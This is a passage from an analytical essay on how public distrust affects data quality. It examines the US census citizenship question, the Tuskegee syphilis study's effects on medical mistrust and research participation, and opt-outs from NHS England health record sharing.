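| At least one noncitizen | 42.3% | 40.7% |
| All members noncitizens | 38.4% | 36.2% |
| At least one ITIN holder | 27.5% | 24.4% |

Response in ITIN households fell by 3.1 percentage points, or 11%. These households made up only 2.4% of addresses, so the drop lowered the national rate by less than a tenth of a point (0.024 × 3.1), too little for the national comparison to detect.

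Some people who responded also withheld information. The share of online respondents who quit partway rose from 1.1% to 1.7% overall and from 3.3% to 6.8% in ITIN households. Others stated how many people lived with them but did not describe them all. In ITIN households, the average number of people left undescribed doubled from 0.12 to 0.24. Brown and Heggeness conclude that the citizenship question would make existing undercounts more unequal.

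Before the test, Bureau economists had predicted a larger effect. They compared how the same households responded to the 2010 census, which had no citizenship question, and the 2010 ACS, which had one. Response to the ACS was lower than response to the census by 8.9 percentage points among all-citizen households and by 20.7 points among households that might include a noncitizen. Most of the gap between the two groups remained after the economists adjusted for income, language and other characteristics. Updating the result to 2017, they expected the question to lower response by 8.0 points in the second group. That group made up 28.1% of households, so national response would fall by 2.2 points.

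The weak point of this difference-in-differences estimate is the comparison between the two forms. The ACS had 75 questions and the census had ten. If immigrants find a long English form harder than other people do, part of the 8 points reflects the form's length. The economists' other finding is harder to explain by length. In the ACS, 39.7% of people listed as noncitizens in Social Security records were reported as citizens, while only 0.4% of listed citizens were reported as noncitizens. Some of the listed noncitizens had naturalised without updating their records, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some respondents also answered strategically.

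### An independent experiment

Researchers outside the government also found large effects. In *Estimating the Effect of Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census*, Baum, Dietrich and colleagues (2019) gave 9,035 people an online copy of the census form and included the citizenship question for a random half. The question raised the share of later questions that people skipped by 3.1 percentage points. The increase was 11.0 points among Hispanic respondents born in Mexico or Central America. Among those born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, most of whom are citizens, it was 1.8 points and could have been due to chance. This fits fear of enforcement better than general annoyance at an extra question.

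Hispanic respondents also identified a smaller share of their household members as Hispanic, 53.4% instead of 59.4%. From such differences, Baum and colleagues projected that the 2020 census would record 6.07 million fewer Hispanic people. There is little reason to trust that number. They gave a range of 5.8 to 6.4 million, but the drop in their own sample was uncertain by nearly half its size in either direction. The projection also counts people as missing when a question about them was skipped, but the Bureau contacts households again when forms are incomplete and fills in some of the remaining gaps statistically.

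The researchers also told a separately chosen half of the respondents that the Census Bureau would receive their answers. These people skipped slightly more of the first four questions but no more of the later ones. If fear of the government drove the results, naming the Bureau should have had a clearer effect. The respondents were paid volunteers, though, and people who are very afraid of the government may not join survey panels.

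### Why the estimates disagree

Many of the most alarming forecasts came from asking people what they would do. Brown and Heggeness cite a survey in which undocumented immigrants were 55 percentage points less likely to say they would take part if the census asked about citizenship. Research on the 2010 census found that stated intentions predict behaviour poorly. The randomised test recorded what people did with a form from the Bureau, so it is the best evidence on the effect of the question itself.

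The test is weaker evidence about the effect of the controversy. It began on 13 June 2019, two weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and people in both halves of the sample had been hearing about the question for more than a year. Someone who had already decided to avoid the census would have thrown away either version of the form. Suppose 40% of a fearful group would have responded without the controversy, the news lowered this to 28%, and seeing the question on the form lowered it to 25%. The test would measure a drop of 3 points, although the news and the question together had lowered the response rate by 15.

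NPR's *Census Bureau finds Latinos, Asians sensitive to now-blocked citizenship question* (2019) reports that the Bureau acknowledged this. Its officials cautioned that public opinion might have influenced the responses and that the results might not carry over to the census. The government's decision in July to drop the question may also have reassured some people who had not yet returned the form.

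Brown and Heggeness looked for an effect of the publicity in the ACS, which included the citizenship question throughout. Between 2016 and 2019, response fell by 0.8 points in ITIN households and rose by 0.6 points in US-born non-Hispanic White ones. The relative loss of about 1.3 points is much smaller than in the invented example, and it would also include the effect of stricter immigration policy. However, only a quarter of ITIN households were answering the ACS to begin with, and the most fearful may have stopped before 2016.

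None of these studies varied what people knew about the question's purpose. They show that asking about citizenship deters some people from taking part, but not whether an honest explanation would have persuaded them to do so.

### Distrust and other reasons for missing people

A household that ignores its form may still be counted. The Bureau sends someone to the door, up to six times in 2010, and then asks a neighbour. These follow-up methods produce less accurate data. In 2010, 97.3% of the people recorded on mailed forms were correct entries, compared with 70.2% of those described by neighbours or other outsiders. The 2019 test stopped before the follow-up stage, so nobody knows how much of the lost response would have become an undercount.

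Much of the non-response is unrelated to citizenship. In the test, the response rate of ITIN households was 43 percentage points lower than that of US-born White households even without the citizenship question, and adding the question widened the gap by only 2.4 points. Some of this gap may reflect older fears, since research on the 1990 and 2000 censuses had linked worries about confidentiality to lower response. But large households, people who move often, and residents of apartments and mobile homes also responded less. When Brown and Heggeness adjusted for such circumstances, the part of the gap associated with having an ITIN holder in the household fell from 19 points to 14.

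The quality of address lists also affects response rates. The postal service returned at least one letter from about 9% of the addresses in the test, and almost nobody at those addresses responded. Distrust of the form can't explain nonresponse by people who never received it.

PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census—and Why Should You Care?* reports that the 2020 census missed young children more than any other age group. The net undercount of children under five was 2.8% in the second survey and 5.4% in demographic analysis. Adults often leave out a baby, or a grandchild who lives with them part of the time, because they don't realise the child should be counted. Some parents may be hiding a child from the government, but that can hardly be the main reason, since most young children are citizens by birth.

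The pattern of undercounts across states does not suggest that immigrants' fears were the cause either. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the census missed 5.0% of people in Arkansas, 4.8% in Tennessee and 4.1% in Mississippi, where few immigrants live, compared with 3.5% in Florida and 2.0% in Illinois, which have many more.

The citizenship question never appeared on the 2020 form, so the best evidence that the controversy did lasting harm is the tripling of the Hispanic undercount. But the pandemic also disrupted that census, and the government cut the home visits short. The Asian population went from no measurable error to an overcount, although response in some neighbourhoods with many Asian residents had also fallen in the 2019 test. Distrust probably added to the Hispanic undercount, but no one has been able to say by how much.

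### Plans for the 2030 census

The citizenship question returned in the summer of 2026, when the Bureau tested its methods for the 2030 census in Huntsville, Alabama, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Bureau used a long survey that includes the question and takes 40 minutes, instead of the short census form, which takes ten. Schneider (2026), in *Confusion and suspicion over 2026 census test questions in South Carolina city*, quotes Spartanburg residents who found the survey confusing and intrusive. Their complaints are weak evidence about the citizenship question in particular, because the form also took four times as long to fill in. Postal workers also knocked on doors in Spartanburg for the first time, so even a low response rate there would be hard to interpret.

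On 9 September the administration proposed a rule for the 2030 census. The rule would leave noncitizens out of the count that determines each state's seats in Congress and remove the questions on race and ethnicity. Wang (2026) notes in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* that the Fourteenth Amendment requires that count to include the "whole number of persons in each state". Margo Anderson, the historian who helped to uncover the wartime disclosures, describes the proposal in *The 2030 Census is in Trouble* (2026) and adds that Bureau staff have been told not to communicate with the public.

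The political purpose that opponents suspected in 2018 is now largely public. If noncitizens don't respond to the 2030 census, they may be objecting to a use of the data that the government has announced. Removing the questions on race and ethnicity would make any resulting undercount harder to detect, because the Bureau could no longer compare its count of Hispanic residents with an independent estimate, as it did in 2020.

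People have more reason to fear data sharing than they did in 2018. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let immigration officers request the addresses of certain taxpayers, mainly people under deportation orders. The agreement did not cover census answers, which have their own legal protection. But it affected ITIN holders, whose households had reacted most strongly to the citizenship question. They cannot be sure that a later agreement would also exclude census answers.

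It is hard to tell whether immigrants have begun to avoid surveys. The Pew Research Center, using the government's monthly household survey, estimated that the immigrant population fell from 53.3 million in January 2025 to 51.9 million in June. Some of those people had left the country, but others may have stopped answering the survey or stopped telling interviewers that they were born abroad. Matching the sampled addresses to tax records, as Brown and Heggeness did, would help to tell these groups apart, unless immigrants have stopped filing tax returns for the same reason.

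## The Tuskegee syphilis study and mistrust of medicine

People who distrust doctors may go without treatment as well as refuse to take part in research. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for 40 years without curing them. Many people blame the study for Black Americans' mistrust of medicine and their low participation in medical research.

### What the doctors concealed

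In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, most of them poor. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), a summary in *PLoS Medicine*, describes how doctors told the 399 men with syphilis they were being treated for "bad blood", hid the purpose of the study from them, and withheld penicillin when it became available. For taking part, the men got medical examinations, hot meals and money for their burial. At least 28 of them died of syphilis, and the disease spread to 40 of their wives and 19 of their children.

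The doctors hid all this from the men. They did publish updates on the study in medical journals, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. Most of the public first heard of the study on 25 July 1972, when the Washington Star printed an article by Jean Heller. The government ended the study that year.

Secrecy kept the men in the study, since few would have stayed if they had known that a cure existed and that the doctors were withholding it. But secrecy did not guarantee good data, because some participants in this study of untreated syphilis were treated. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) cites published tables of these participants, some of whom received penicillin.

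### Doctor visits and deaths after 1972

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, the economists Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tested whether news of the study kept Black men away from doctors. They took doctor and hospital visits from a national health survey for 1969 to 1977, and deaths from official records for 1968 to 1987. They focused on people aged 45 to 74, for whom regular care makes the most difference to survival.

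Alsan and Wanamaker add a third comparison to difference-in-differences. They measured how Black men's outcomes changed after 1972, subtracted the change among White men, and compared the result between places nearer to and farther from Macon County. If the share of Black men who see a doctor falls by five percentage points relative to White men in one state, and by one point in a state 1,000 km farther from Macon County, the estimated effect of being 1,000 km closer is a four-point fall. Anything that affected all Black men equally, or all men in one state equally, cancels out. They then repeated the analysis with Black women in place of White men.

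Four points is also what they found for the chance of seeing a doctor in the past year. The other estimates, again for each 1,000 km closer to Tuskegee, were:

| Outcome for Black men | Compared with White men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits per year | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Chance of a hospital admission in the past year | −2.5 points | −1.7 points |
| Death rate, all causes | +4% | +9% |
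| Death rate, chronic diseases | +7% | +11% |

Black men closer to Tuskegee went into hospital less often but spent more nights there, which would fit with them putting off treatment until they were seriously ill. The estimated loss of life expectancy at age 45 was 1.4 years in the 2016 version of the study. In the later abstract it is up to 1.5 years, or about 35% of the gap between Black and White men in 1980.

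The evidence that mistrust caused this is weaker. It comes from a 1998 national opinion survey, in which Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were less likely to trust their doctor's judgement. The difference was 9 points relative to White men and 12 relative to Black women for each standard deviation of distance. But the survey was 26 years after the news broke, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with. Alsan and Wanamaker also counted as mistrustful people who neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted their doctor.

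### How the news could change a decision

Alsan and Wanamaker (2017), in an appendix to the study, model how a person might react. Nobody knows whether the medical system is good, meaning that a share q of doctors (more than half) are trustworthy, or bad, meaning that only 1 − q are. Someone who thought it good with probability p and then hears bad news lowers that probability to

p′ = (1 − q)p / [(1 − q)p + q(1 − p)]

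The person's chance of meeting a trustworthy doctor is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), and he makes an appointment only if this is high enough to make the visit worthwhile. Suppose q is 0.7, p is 0.8, and he requires a chance of at least 60%. Before the news, his chance is 62%, so he goes. The news lowers p to 0.63 and his chance to 55%, so he stops going. If a good army doctor had already raised his p to 0.90, the news would only lower it to 0.80, and he would keep going.

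In the model, people with little experience of doctors react most. Alsan and Wanamaker use this to explain why Black women, most of whom had seen doctors during childbirth, did not stay away. They also found that visits fell more among Black men who had never served in the military than among Black veterans, with no such pattern among White men. This supports the model, although veterans also had access to their own hospitals.

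The role of distance is harder to explain, because news of the study reached beyond Alabama. Of 876 newspaper articles about it in 1972, 94.5% came from the Associated Press, which supplies papers across the country. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that men who lived closer felt more similar to the victims. Poorer and less educated men also reacted more strongly, which fits this explanation because most of the victims were poor.

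### Objections to the estimates

The design assumes that nothing else after 1972 harmed older Black men more the closer they lived to Macon County, while sparing Black women and White men. The physician Aaron Carroll doubted this in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). He found it hard to believe that Black men and women did not share their fears. He also noted that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where health care could have been unequal for many other reasons. Hospitals or doctors might also have turned Black men away, which would have reduced their visits even if they trusted medicine.

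Alsan and Wanamaker had already tested the point about geography by repeating their analysis of chronic disease deaths as if the syphilis study had taken place in each of the other areas in the data. The real location gave a larger estimate than 92% of the alternatives in the comparison with White men, and 98% in the comparison with Black women. According to the 2017 appendix, the few areas with larger estimates were all close to Tuskegee. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it also means the method can't distinguish the syphilis study from some other problem in the same part of the South.

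When they looked only at southern states, the effect on deaths remained. The effect on doctor visits was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. They also left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the main analysis because many more Black people had moved there from Alabama than distance would suggest, which made distance a poor measure for these cities. The results held when they used migration from Alabama instead. Still, leaving out cities where distance works poorly makes it look like a more reliable measure than it is.

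Their answer to the point about barriers is only partly convincing. Hospital beds and spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, grew faster near Tuskegee, so a general shortage of care is an unlikely cause. Dental visits also did not fall. But we would expect to see both facts if doctors had begun to treat Black men worse, too.

In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), the economist Robert Kaestner reanalysed the effect on deaths. He concluded that Alsan and Wanamaker's study rested on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty methods, and that it gives no credible evidence of higher mortality. But he accepts that the experiment could plausibly have created mistrust. The journal invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply.

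The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research in which a new community health centre reduced adult deaths by at most 2%. They estimate that living about 800 km closer to Tuskegee raised Black men's death rate by 3 to 7% after 1972. The news would have had to change death rates more than a new health centre did, so a fall in doctor visits is easier to believe than a loss of one and a half years of life.

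A later study has the same weakness. In *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that the racial gap in COVID-19 vaccination closed more slowly in counties nearer to Tuskegee, but also that vaccination rates rose with distance from Tuskegee regardless of a county's racial composition. The syphilis study presumably does not explain why white southerners avoided the vaccine.

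### Knowledge of Tuskegee and treatment today

If the Tuskegee study causes mistrust, people who know about it should be more mistrustful than people who don't. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist tested this in a telephone survey in Baltimore in 2005. Black respondents trusted medical care less than White respondents did, but they were no more likely to know about the study, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. Alsan and Wanamaker dismiss the survey because of criticism of its methods. The result is also compatible with an indirect effect, because a man can learn from his father to avoid doctors without hearing why.

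The Tuskegee Legacy Project, a research team that grew out of a 1994 conference, studied people's willingness to take part in research. Claudio (2007) explains in *Environmental Justice* that the project's questionnaire had one scale for how likely people were to participate and another, the "Guinea Pig Fear Factor Scale", for their misgivings. Black respondents were more fearful than White respondents but, by their own account, just as willing to take part.

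Mistrust may have more recent causes. The historian Susan Reverby, an expert on the study, told the New York Times that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. Another historian, Alice Dreger, said that Black Americans who distrust health care "don't have to look back 40 years" for reasons.

*Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health* (2025) surveyed American liver cancer patients and found high mistrust in 14.2% of Black patients and 0.7% of White patients. Among Black patients, 12.2% said doctors had treated them badly or unfairly because of their race, compared with 3.5% of White patients. More than a fifth of Black patients also thought that doctors hid information from people of their race, so suspicion of secrecy is still part of the mistrust. The patients were already in treatment, so the survey would have missed people who mistrust doctors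 enough to stay away.

*They don't care to study it* (2024) reports interviews with patients who have a blood cancer and with their carers. Black participants said that Tuskegee still shaped their beliefs. Past abuse and present treatment can reinforce each other, because a patient who knows about Tuskegee may read more into a doctor's rudeness.

### Who says yes to research

In 1996 a committee on the legacy of the Tuskegee study called it "a significant factor" in Black Americans' low participation in clinical trials. This would be true only if Black Americans refused invitations from researchers more often than other people do.

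For *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* (2005), David Wendler and colleagues collected every published health study they could find that reported consent by race or ethnicity. The 20 studies covered the decisions of more than 70,000 people. In the three that involved only interviews or other research without treatment, 82.2% of Black people and 83.5% of White people agreed to take part. In ten trials of treatments, 45.3% of Black people and 41.8% of White people agreed. Both differences could be due to chance.

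These records of actual decisions are a reason to look at who gets invited. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients are eligible for a study, and the researchers invite 200 of the Black patients and 400 of the White patients. With the consent rates from the interview studies, 164 Black and 334 White patients enrol, and almost all of the difference comes from the invitations.

Researchers can exclude Black patients without meaning to. They may recruit at hospitals that few Black people use, or require visits that someone without a car or paid leave can't make. A doctor who assumes that Black patients will refuse may not ask them. *Why Are Ethnic Minorities Under-Represented in US Research Studies?*, a commentary on the review, objects that people had blamed the low numbers on minorities' attitudes, often without strong evidence.

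But the review does not rule out an effect of distrust, because researchers rarely invite people who avoid doctors to join studies. If Alsan and Wanamaker are right about doctor visits, mistrust would reduce the number of Black patients researchers can ask, without necessarily changing the consent rate among those they do ask.

The evidence on storing samples for later research is mixed. Several earlier studies found that Black Americans were less likely to donate blood or tissue samples. But *Consent to Specimen Storage and Continuing Studies by Race and Ethnicity* found that Black participants in a national health survey in 2011 and 2012 agreed to storage about as often as White participants. It suggests that recruiters may have built up trust or made a special effort. Asian participants and Hispanic participants of non-Mexican origin agreed less often, which the Tuskegee study does not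 obviously explain. All participants had already agreed to take part in a government health survey, so they were probably more trusting than average.

### From fewer visits to worse data

Alsan and Wanamaker measured health care use and deaths, not the quality of data. Fewer doctor visits make medical data worse because trials lose potential participants and medical records become less complete.

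The second problem can arise even if nobody refuses to share data. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups have high blood pressure, and doctors record it only in the people they see. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second see a doctor, the records will show high blood pressure in 24% of the first group and 18% of the second. A researcher relying on the records would conclude that the second group was healthier. Patients in England who opt out of sharing their health records still have a record with their doctor, but someone who never made an appointment has no record to share.

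Even if the news from Tuskegee did cause such gaps, secrecy would be only part of the reason. In 1972, newspapers reported that government doctors had deceived their patients and left them untreated for decades. The lack of treatment would have frightened people even if the doctors had been open about it from the start.

The distrust that Alsan and Wanamaker were trying to measure may have biased their data. The Public Health Service, which had run the Tuskegee study, sponsored the health survey they used, although Census Bureau staff did the interviews. Alsan and Wanamaker acknowledge that mistrustful people might have refused to answer, and argue that the true effect is therefore probably larger than their estimate. This is right only if the people who refused the survey had reduced their visits to doctors more than the people who answered it had.

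## Patients in England who opted out of sharing health records

Patients in England can withhold their records from researchers and still see their doctor. The National Health Service (NHS) treats almost everyone, so its records cover nearly the whole population. Since 2014 patients have been able to stop the NHS from using their records for most purposes beyond their own care, and the NHS publishes how many opt out. Since then there have been disputes over a national database called care.data, a second attempt at such a database in 2021, and a data platform from the American company Palantir.

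### care.data, 2013 to 2016

*Citizen science or scientific citizenship?* explains that a 2012 law allowed a new state body to collect the records of all NHS patients and use them for research and other purposes without consulting the patients. The NHS already had a national database of hospital visits. In spring 2013 it announced that care.data would add records from general practitioners (GPs), or family doctors. *Covid-19*, an article on trust in health technology, lists what GPs would send: each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode, gender, vaccinations, diagnoses, prescriptions, referrals and family history.

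NHS England, which runs the health service, informed households by leaflet in January 2014 only because doctors had pressed it to. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* reports that the leaflet was supposed to reach 99% of households, but a BBC poll found that less than a third had received it. Others may have thrown it away unread. There was no national television campaign, and an official oversight panel called the leaflet "not fit for purpose".

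Companies as well as universities could use the anonymised data, but the NHS did not make clear which companies might get it or for what purposes. Patients had some reason to worry. Lewis and Hardelid (2020), in *National data opt out programme*, mention earlier alarm over the release of individual health records to profit-making companies. One of care.data's main aims was "to drive economic growth" by attracting health research to England. The NHS later replaced this with the aim of understanding diseases and developing treatments, according to *Controlling new knowledge*, a study of the politics of genetic data.

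Within weeks of the launch, the NHS delayed care.data by six months. Consultations and pilots followed, and the government closed the programme in July 2016.

Patients could opt out in two ways. A type 1 opt-out kept the record inside the GP practice, and a type 2 opt-out stopped the national data agency from passing on confidential information. *Covid-19* says that over a million people opted out within a few weeks. This is hard to check because regular official figures began only in April 2016, when there were 1.22 million type 2 opt-outs.

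care.data was legal, but Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, argue that it lacked a "social licence", meaning that it obeyed the law without meeting people's expectations. Earlier research suggested that people cooperate with studies that they see as voluntary, fair and good for the public. A patient might have doubted this because nobody had explained care.data to her, or because she understood it and did not want companies to profit from her records. The opt-out statistics do not distinguish between these reasons.

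### The 2021 plan for GP records

In May 2018 the government replaced the type 2 opt-out with the national data opt-out, which patients can set or reverse online. On 12 May 2021 it launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan to collect GP records from all over England in one database, with codes in place of names. Patients had six weeks, until 23 June, to opt out.

News of the plan spread mainly through campaigns against it. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that more than 107,000 people opted out in May. In *NHS national data opt-outs*, Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) counted another 1,339,862 in June. Growth then slowed, and by November the opt-out rate had almost stopped rising.

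| Date | Patients with a type 2 or national opt-out |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2.17% |
| December 2017 | 2.39% |
| December 2018 | 2.8% |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% |
| January 2024 | 5.40% |
| November 2024 | 5.40% |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), and the last figure comes from NHS England's *National data opt-out*. An opt-out remains in force until the patient changes it, so the high rate after 2021 includes patients who forgot about theirs. It is therefore not evidence that people stayed angry for years.

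The government moved the start of the collection from July to September and then dropped the date. It promised to wait until the NHS could delete the records of people who opted out later, had cleared the backlog of opt-out requests, built a secure system in which researchers could work without taking copies away, and told the public more about the plan.

Many people may have chosen the wrong opt-out. Only a type 1 opt-out would keep a GP record in the practice, while the national opt-out limited what the NHS could do with the record after collecting it. In its briefing *GPDOO numbers* (2026), medConfidential, which campaigns for patient confidentiality, blames NHS England for not pointing people to the type 1 form. The group says that type 1 opt-outs rose by only a quarter in 2021, from 2.59% to 3.3%, while national opt-outs more than doubled. The type 1 rise was probably even smaller, because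 2.59% is the rate for 2016, and Piel and colleagues give 3.07% for December 2017.

### Palantir and the opt-outs of 2026

In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract for its Federated Data Platform to a group of companies led by Palantir, known for its work for military and intelligence agencies. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the platform connects data that hospitals and other NHS bodies hold in separate systems, so that staff can schedule operations or manage waiting lists. The government has until December 2026 to decide whether to extend the contract beyond March 2027. Two parliamentary committees have advised against an extension. One, the Health and Social Care Committee, warned that "serious mistrust" of Palantir could deter patients from sharing their data, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to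 drop Palantir data platform*.

Palantir's role was public from the start, but in July 2026 NHS England admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*).

The latest national figures come from a letter that health minister James Frith wrote to the committee on 21 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reports that Frith counted about 20,000 opt-outs when NHS England announced the platform in 2023 and about 60,000 more in the four months before the letter. Another 60,000 opt-outs would raise the national rate from 5.40% in late 2024 to about 5.5%.

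The dispute probably increased opt-outs, but only slightly. There were about 90 times as many opt-outs in June 2021 as in an average month of the recent rise. Some of the 60,000 people might have opted out anyway, since type 2 opt-outs grew by about 10,000 a month in 2016 and 2017. But the national rate hardly changed between late 2021 and late 2024, so ordinary growth probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

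Frith attributed the increase to media interest but was also concerned about mistrust of Palantir. These explanations overlap, because many of the stories were about Palantir. The admission about staff access can't explain much of the increase, since it came only about three weeks before the letter.

Opting out is also a poor way to avoid Palantir. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament in June that the national opt-out does not apply to products on the company's NHS data platform. A patient who opts out because of Palantir therefore leaves her data on its software and withholds it from researchers who may have no connection to the company. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September, 44,000 people had instead filed objections to the platform under data protection law. These objections are better evidence of opposition to the platform than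 the opt-outs, but the opt-out statistics do not include them.

### Who opted out

Tazare and colleagues compared opt-out rates at the end of May and the end of June 2021:

| Group | May 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0 to 9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 2.88% | 5.70% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70 to 79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |
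| Female | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Male | 2.51% | 4.41% |

Before the surge, people in their seventies had the highest opt-out rate. A month later, people in their thirties did. A researcher comparing health data from before and after June 2021 might therefore mistake a change in who opted out for a change in health.

Opt-out rates also differed by ethnicity, at least in the earlier figures. Piel and colleagues report type 2 opt-out rates among hospital outpatients of 4.61% for Black patients, 2.87% for White patients and 1.91% for Asian patients. They also found lower rates in the most deprived areas, but Tazare and colleagues saw no clear relationship with deprivation in 2021.

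Opt-out rates varied more between places, ranging from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham in June 2021. Leicester's rate had more than tripled in a month.

Some of these differences may reflect doctors' decisions. In December 2017, 24 practices had type 2 rates above 50%, and a few reported more opt-outs than patients. Piel and colleagues doubt that nearly all of the thousands of patients at one practice would have asked to opt out. medConfidential replies that when the NHS wrote to people with type 2 opt-outs in 2018, there was no sign of surprise or objections. But patients who didn't mind being opted out had no reason to complain, and medConfidential itself suggests that some GPs may have opted patients out as a precaution. If they did, the statistics partly measure GPs' distrust.

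### What missing records do to the results

In December 2018, 10.08% of patients in Oldham, near Manchester, had opted out, compared with 2.8% nationally. Lewis and Hardelid estimated how many deliveries were missing from the town's published maternity figures, which recorded 792 caesareans among 2,797 deliveries. If mothers opted out at the same rate as Oldham's patients overall, the true total would have been 3,111 (2,797 / (1 − 0.1008)), so 314 were missing.

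| Caesareans among the 314 missing deliveries | True caesarean rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Same share as in the published data | 28.3% |
| All | 35.6% |

The range is much wider for rare outcomes. The published share of babies born under 1,500 grams was 1.22%, but the true share could be anywhere from 1.1% to 11.2%.

These are the most extreme possibilities, and the real errors are probably much smaller. If 35% of the missing women had caesareans, the true rate would be 29.0%, within the published margin of error of 26.7% to 30.0%. Opt-outs would then distort this local figure less than chance. In national statistics, which cover far more births, the bias could matter more than chance.

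Tazare and colleagues estimated how random opt-outs would affect a hypothetical study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting that a rare cancer had become 22% more common. The chance fell to 78% if 5% of the adults opted out, and to 71% if 20% did. At the present national opt-out rate, the smaller sample is a minor problem for a study of this kind.

The greater danger is a false link between two conditions. Suppose anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, but people with either are more likely to opt out: 5% of those with neither condition, 10% of those with one, and 20% of those with both. The odds ratio compares the odds of cancer in people with and without anxiety, and should be 1. Among the people who remain in the data it is

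(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.94

so anxiety seems to protect slightly against cancer. The opt-out rates here are invented, because the NHS does not publish rates by diagnosis.

For the same reason, researchers struggle to correct the error. Weighting, the usual remedy for non-response bias, would require them to know more about who is missing. Lewis and Hardelid warn that filling the gaps statistically could even add bias, because the NHS removes a person's entire record from the data.

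### The case against opting out

People who defend the use of health records argue that an opt-out can harm others. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* appeals to the duty of easy rescue, which holds that people should prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. On this view, sharing a record requires almost no sacrifice from a patient and may help save lives. But this assumes that the risk to the patient is small, which distrustful patients doubt.

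Piel and colleagues are particularly worried about research on pollution and disease. The NHS could override type 2 opt-outs to deal with an infectious outbreak, but had no similar exemption for cancer or heart disease. In 2017 the opt-out rate was 9.06% in the London district of Camden and 1.04% in Kensington and Chelsea. Such differences could hide a real cluster of illness near an airport or an incinerator, or suggest a false one. Checking for this would also slow urgent investigations.

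medConfidential calls such harms hypothetical. It points out that officials once said opt-outs would ruin England's cancer registry, and they did not. It also argues that researchers would have publicised any harm that opt-outs had done to pandemic research, which relied on GP records without the type 1 patients. This is some evidence against a very large effect. But a small bias could go unnoticed, because nobody can compare the results with those from the missing records. Tazare and colleagues conclude that the effect cannot be quantified, and neither they nor Lewis and Hardelid identify a patient whom opt-outs harmed.

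Researchers probably lost more from the failure of the two databases than from the opt-outs. When the government closed care.data and postponed the 2021 plan, researchers lost a planned national collection that would have included the records of the roughly 95% of patients who had not opted out. Similarly, few Dutch people refused the 1971 census, but the commotion made officials reluctant to hold another.

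### Secrecy, profit or Palantir

The best evidence that poor communication caused opt-outs comes from Salford, next to Manchester. When the NHS combined GP and hospital records there in the 2000s, it sent every patient a letter that explained the plan and asked whether they wanted to opt out. Fewer than 0.2% of nearly a quarter of a million patients opted out. Lewis and Hardelid contrast this letter with care.data's leaflet, but the plans also differed. A shared local record helps a patient's own doctors, so people in Salford may have liked the plan more.

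In surveys, explaining the rules seems to make people more likely to opt out. According to medConfidential, nearly 50% of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of how the NHS uses data, up from about 40% in 2014. If they mean it, many records remain in the system only because people don't know how they are used. But people often don't do what they tell pollsters. *The NHS Federated Data Platform and Palantir* (2023), a report by Foxglove, which campaigns against Palantir's contract, cites a YouGov poll in which 48% of adults who had not opted out said they were likely to if a private company ran the platform. That would be around 20 million people, whereas 20,000 opted out when Palantir won the contract.

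Knowing more about safeguards may reassure people without making them accept every use. Lewis and Hardelid cite findings from England that people who knew more about how research works were more willing to let researchers use records without explicit consent. They also report that people are largely positive about university and NHS researchers but uneasy about drug companies and insurers making a profit. An open description of care.data would have had to mention commercial users, so it might have discouraged some patients from sharing their records.

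The purpose of the 2021 plan probably mattered as well. In 2020 the NHS collected GP records for use in the pandemic only, and told patients they could opt out. According to medConfidential, almost nobody did. A year later the NHS wanted similar records for general planning and research, and over a million people opted out. So most of them probably didn't object to national collection of GP records in itself, although the emergency may also have made patients more willing to share their records in 2020.

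The short notice in 2021 is the clearest example of secrecy in these disputes, but it also set a deadline. Patients who might have put off the decision had a reason to act by 23 June, and they could do so online instead of through their GP. Neither care.data in 2014 nor the Palantir dispute combined a deadline with an online form, so the small response to Palantir does not prove that patients care less about the company than they did about the secrecy of 2021.

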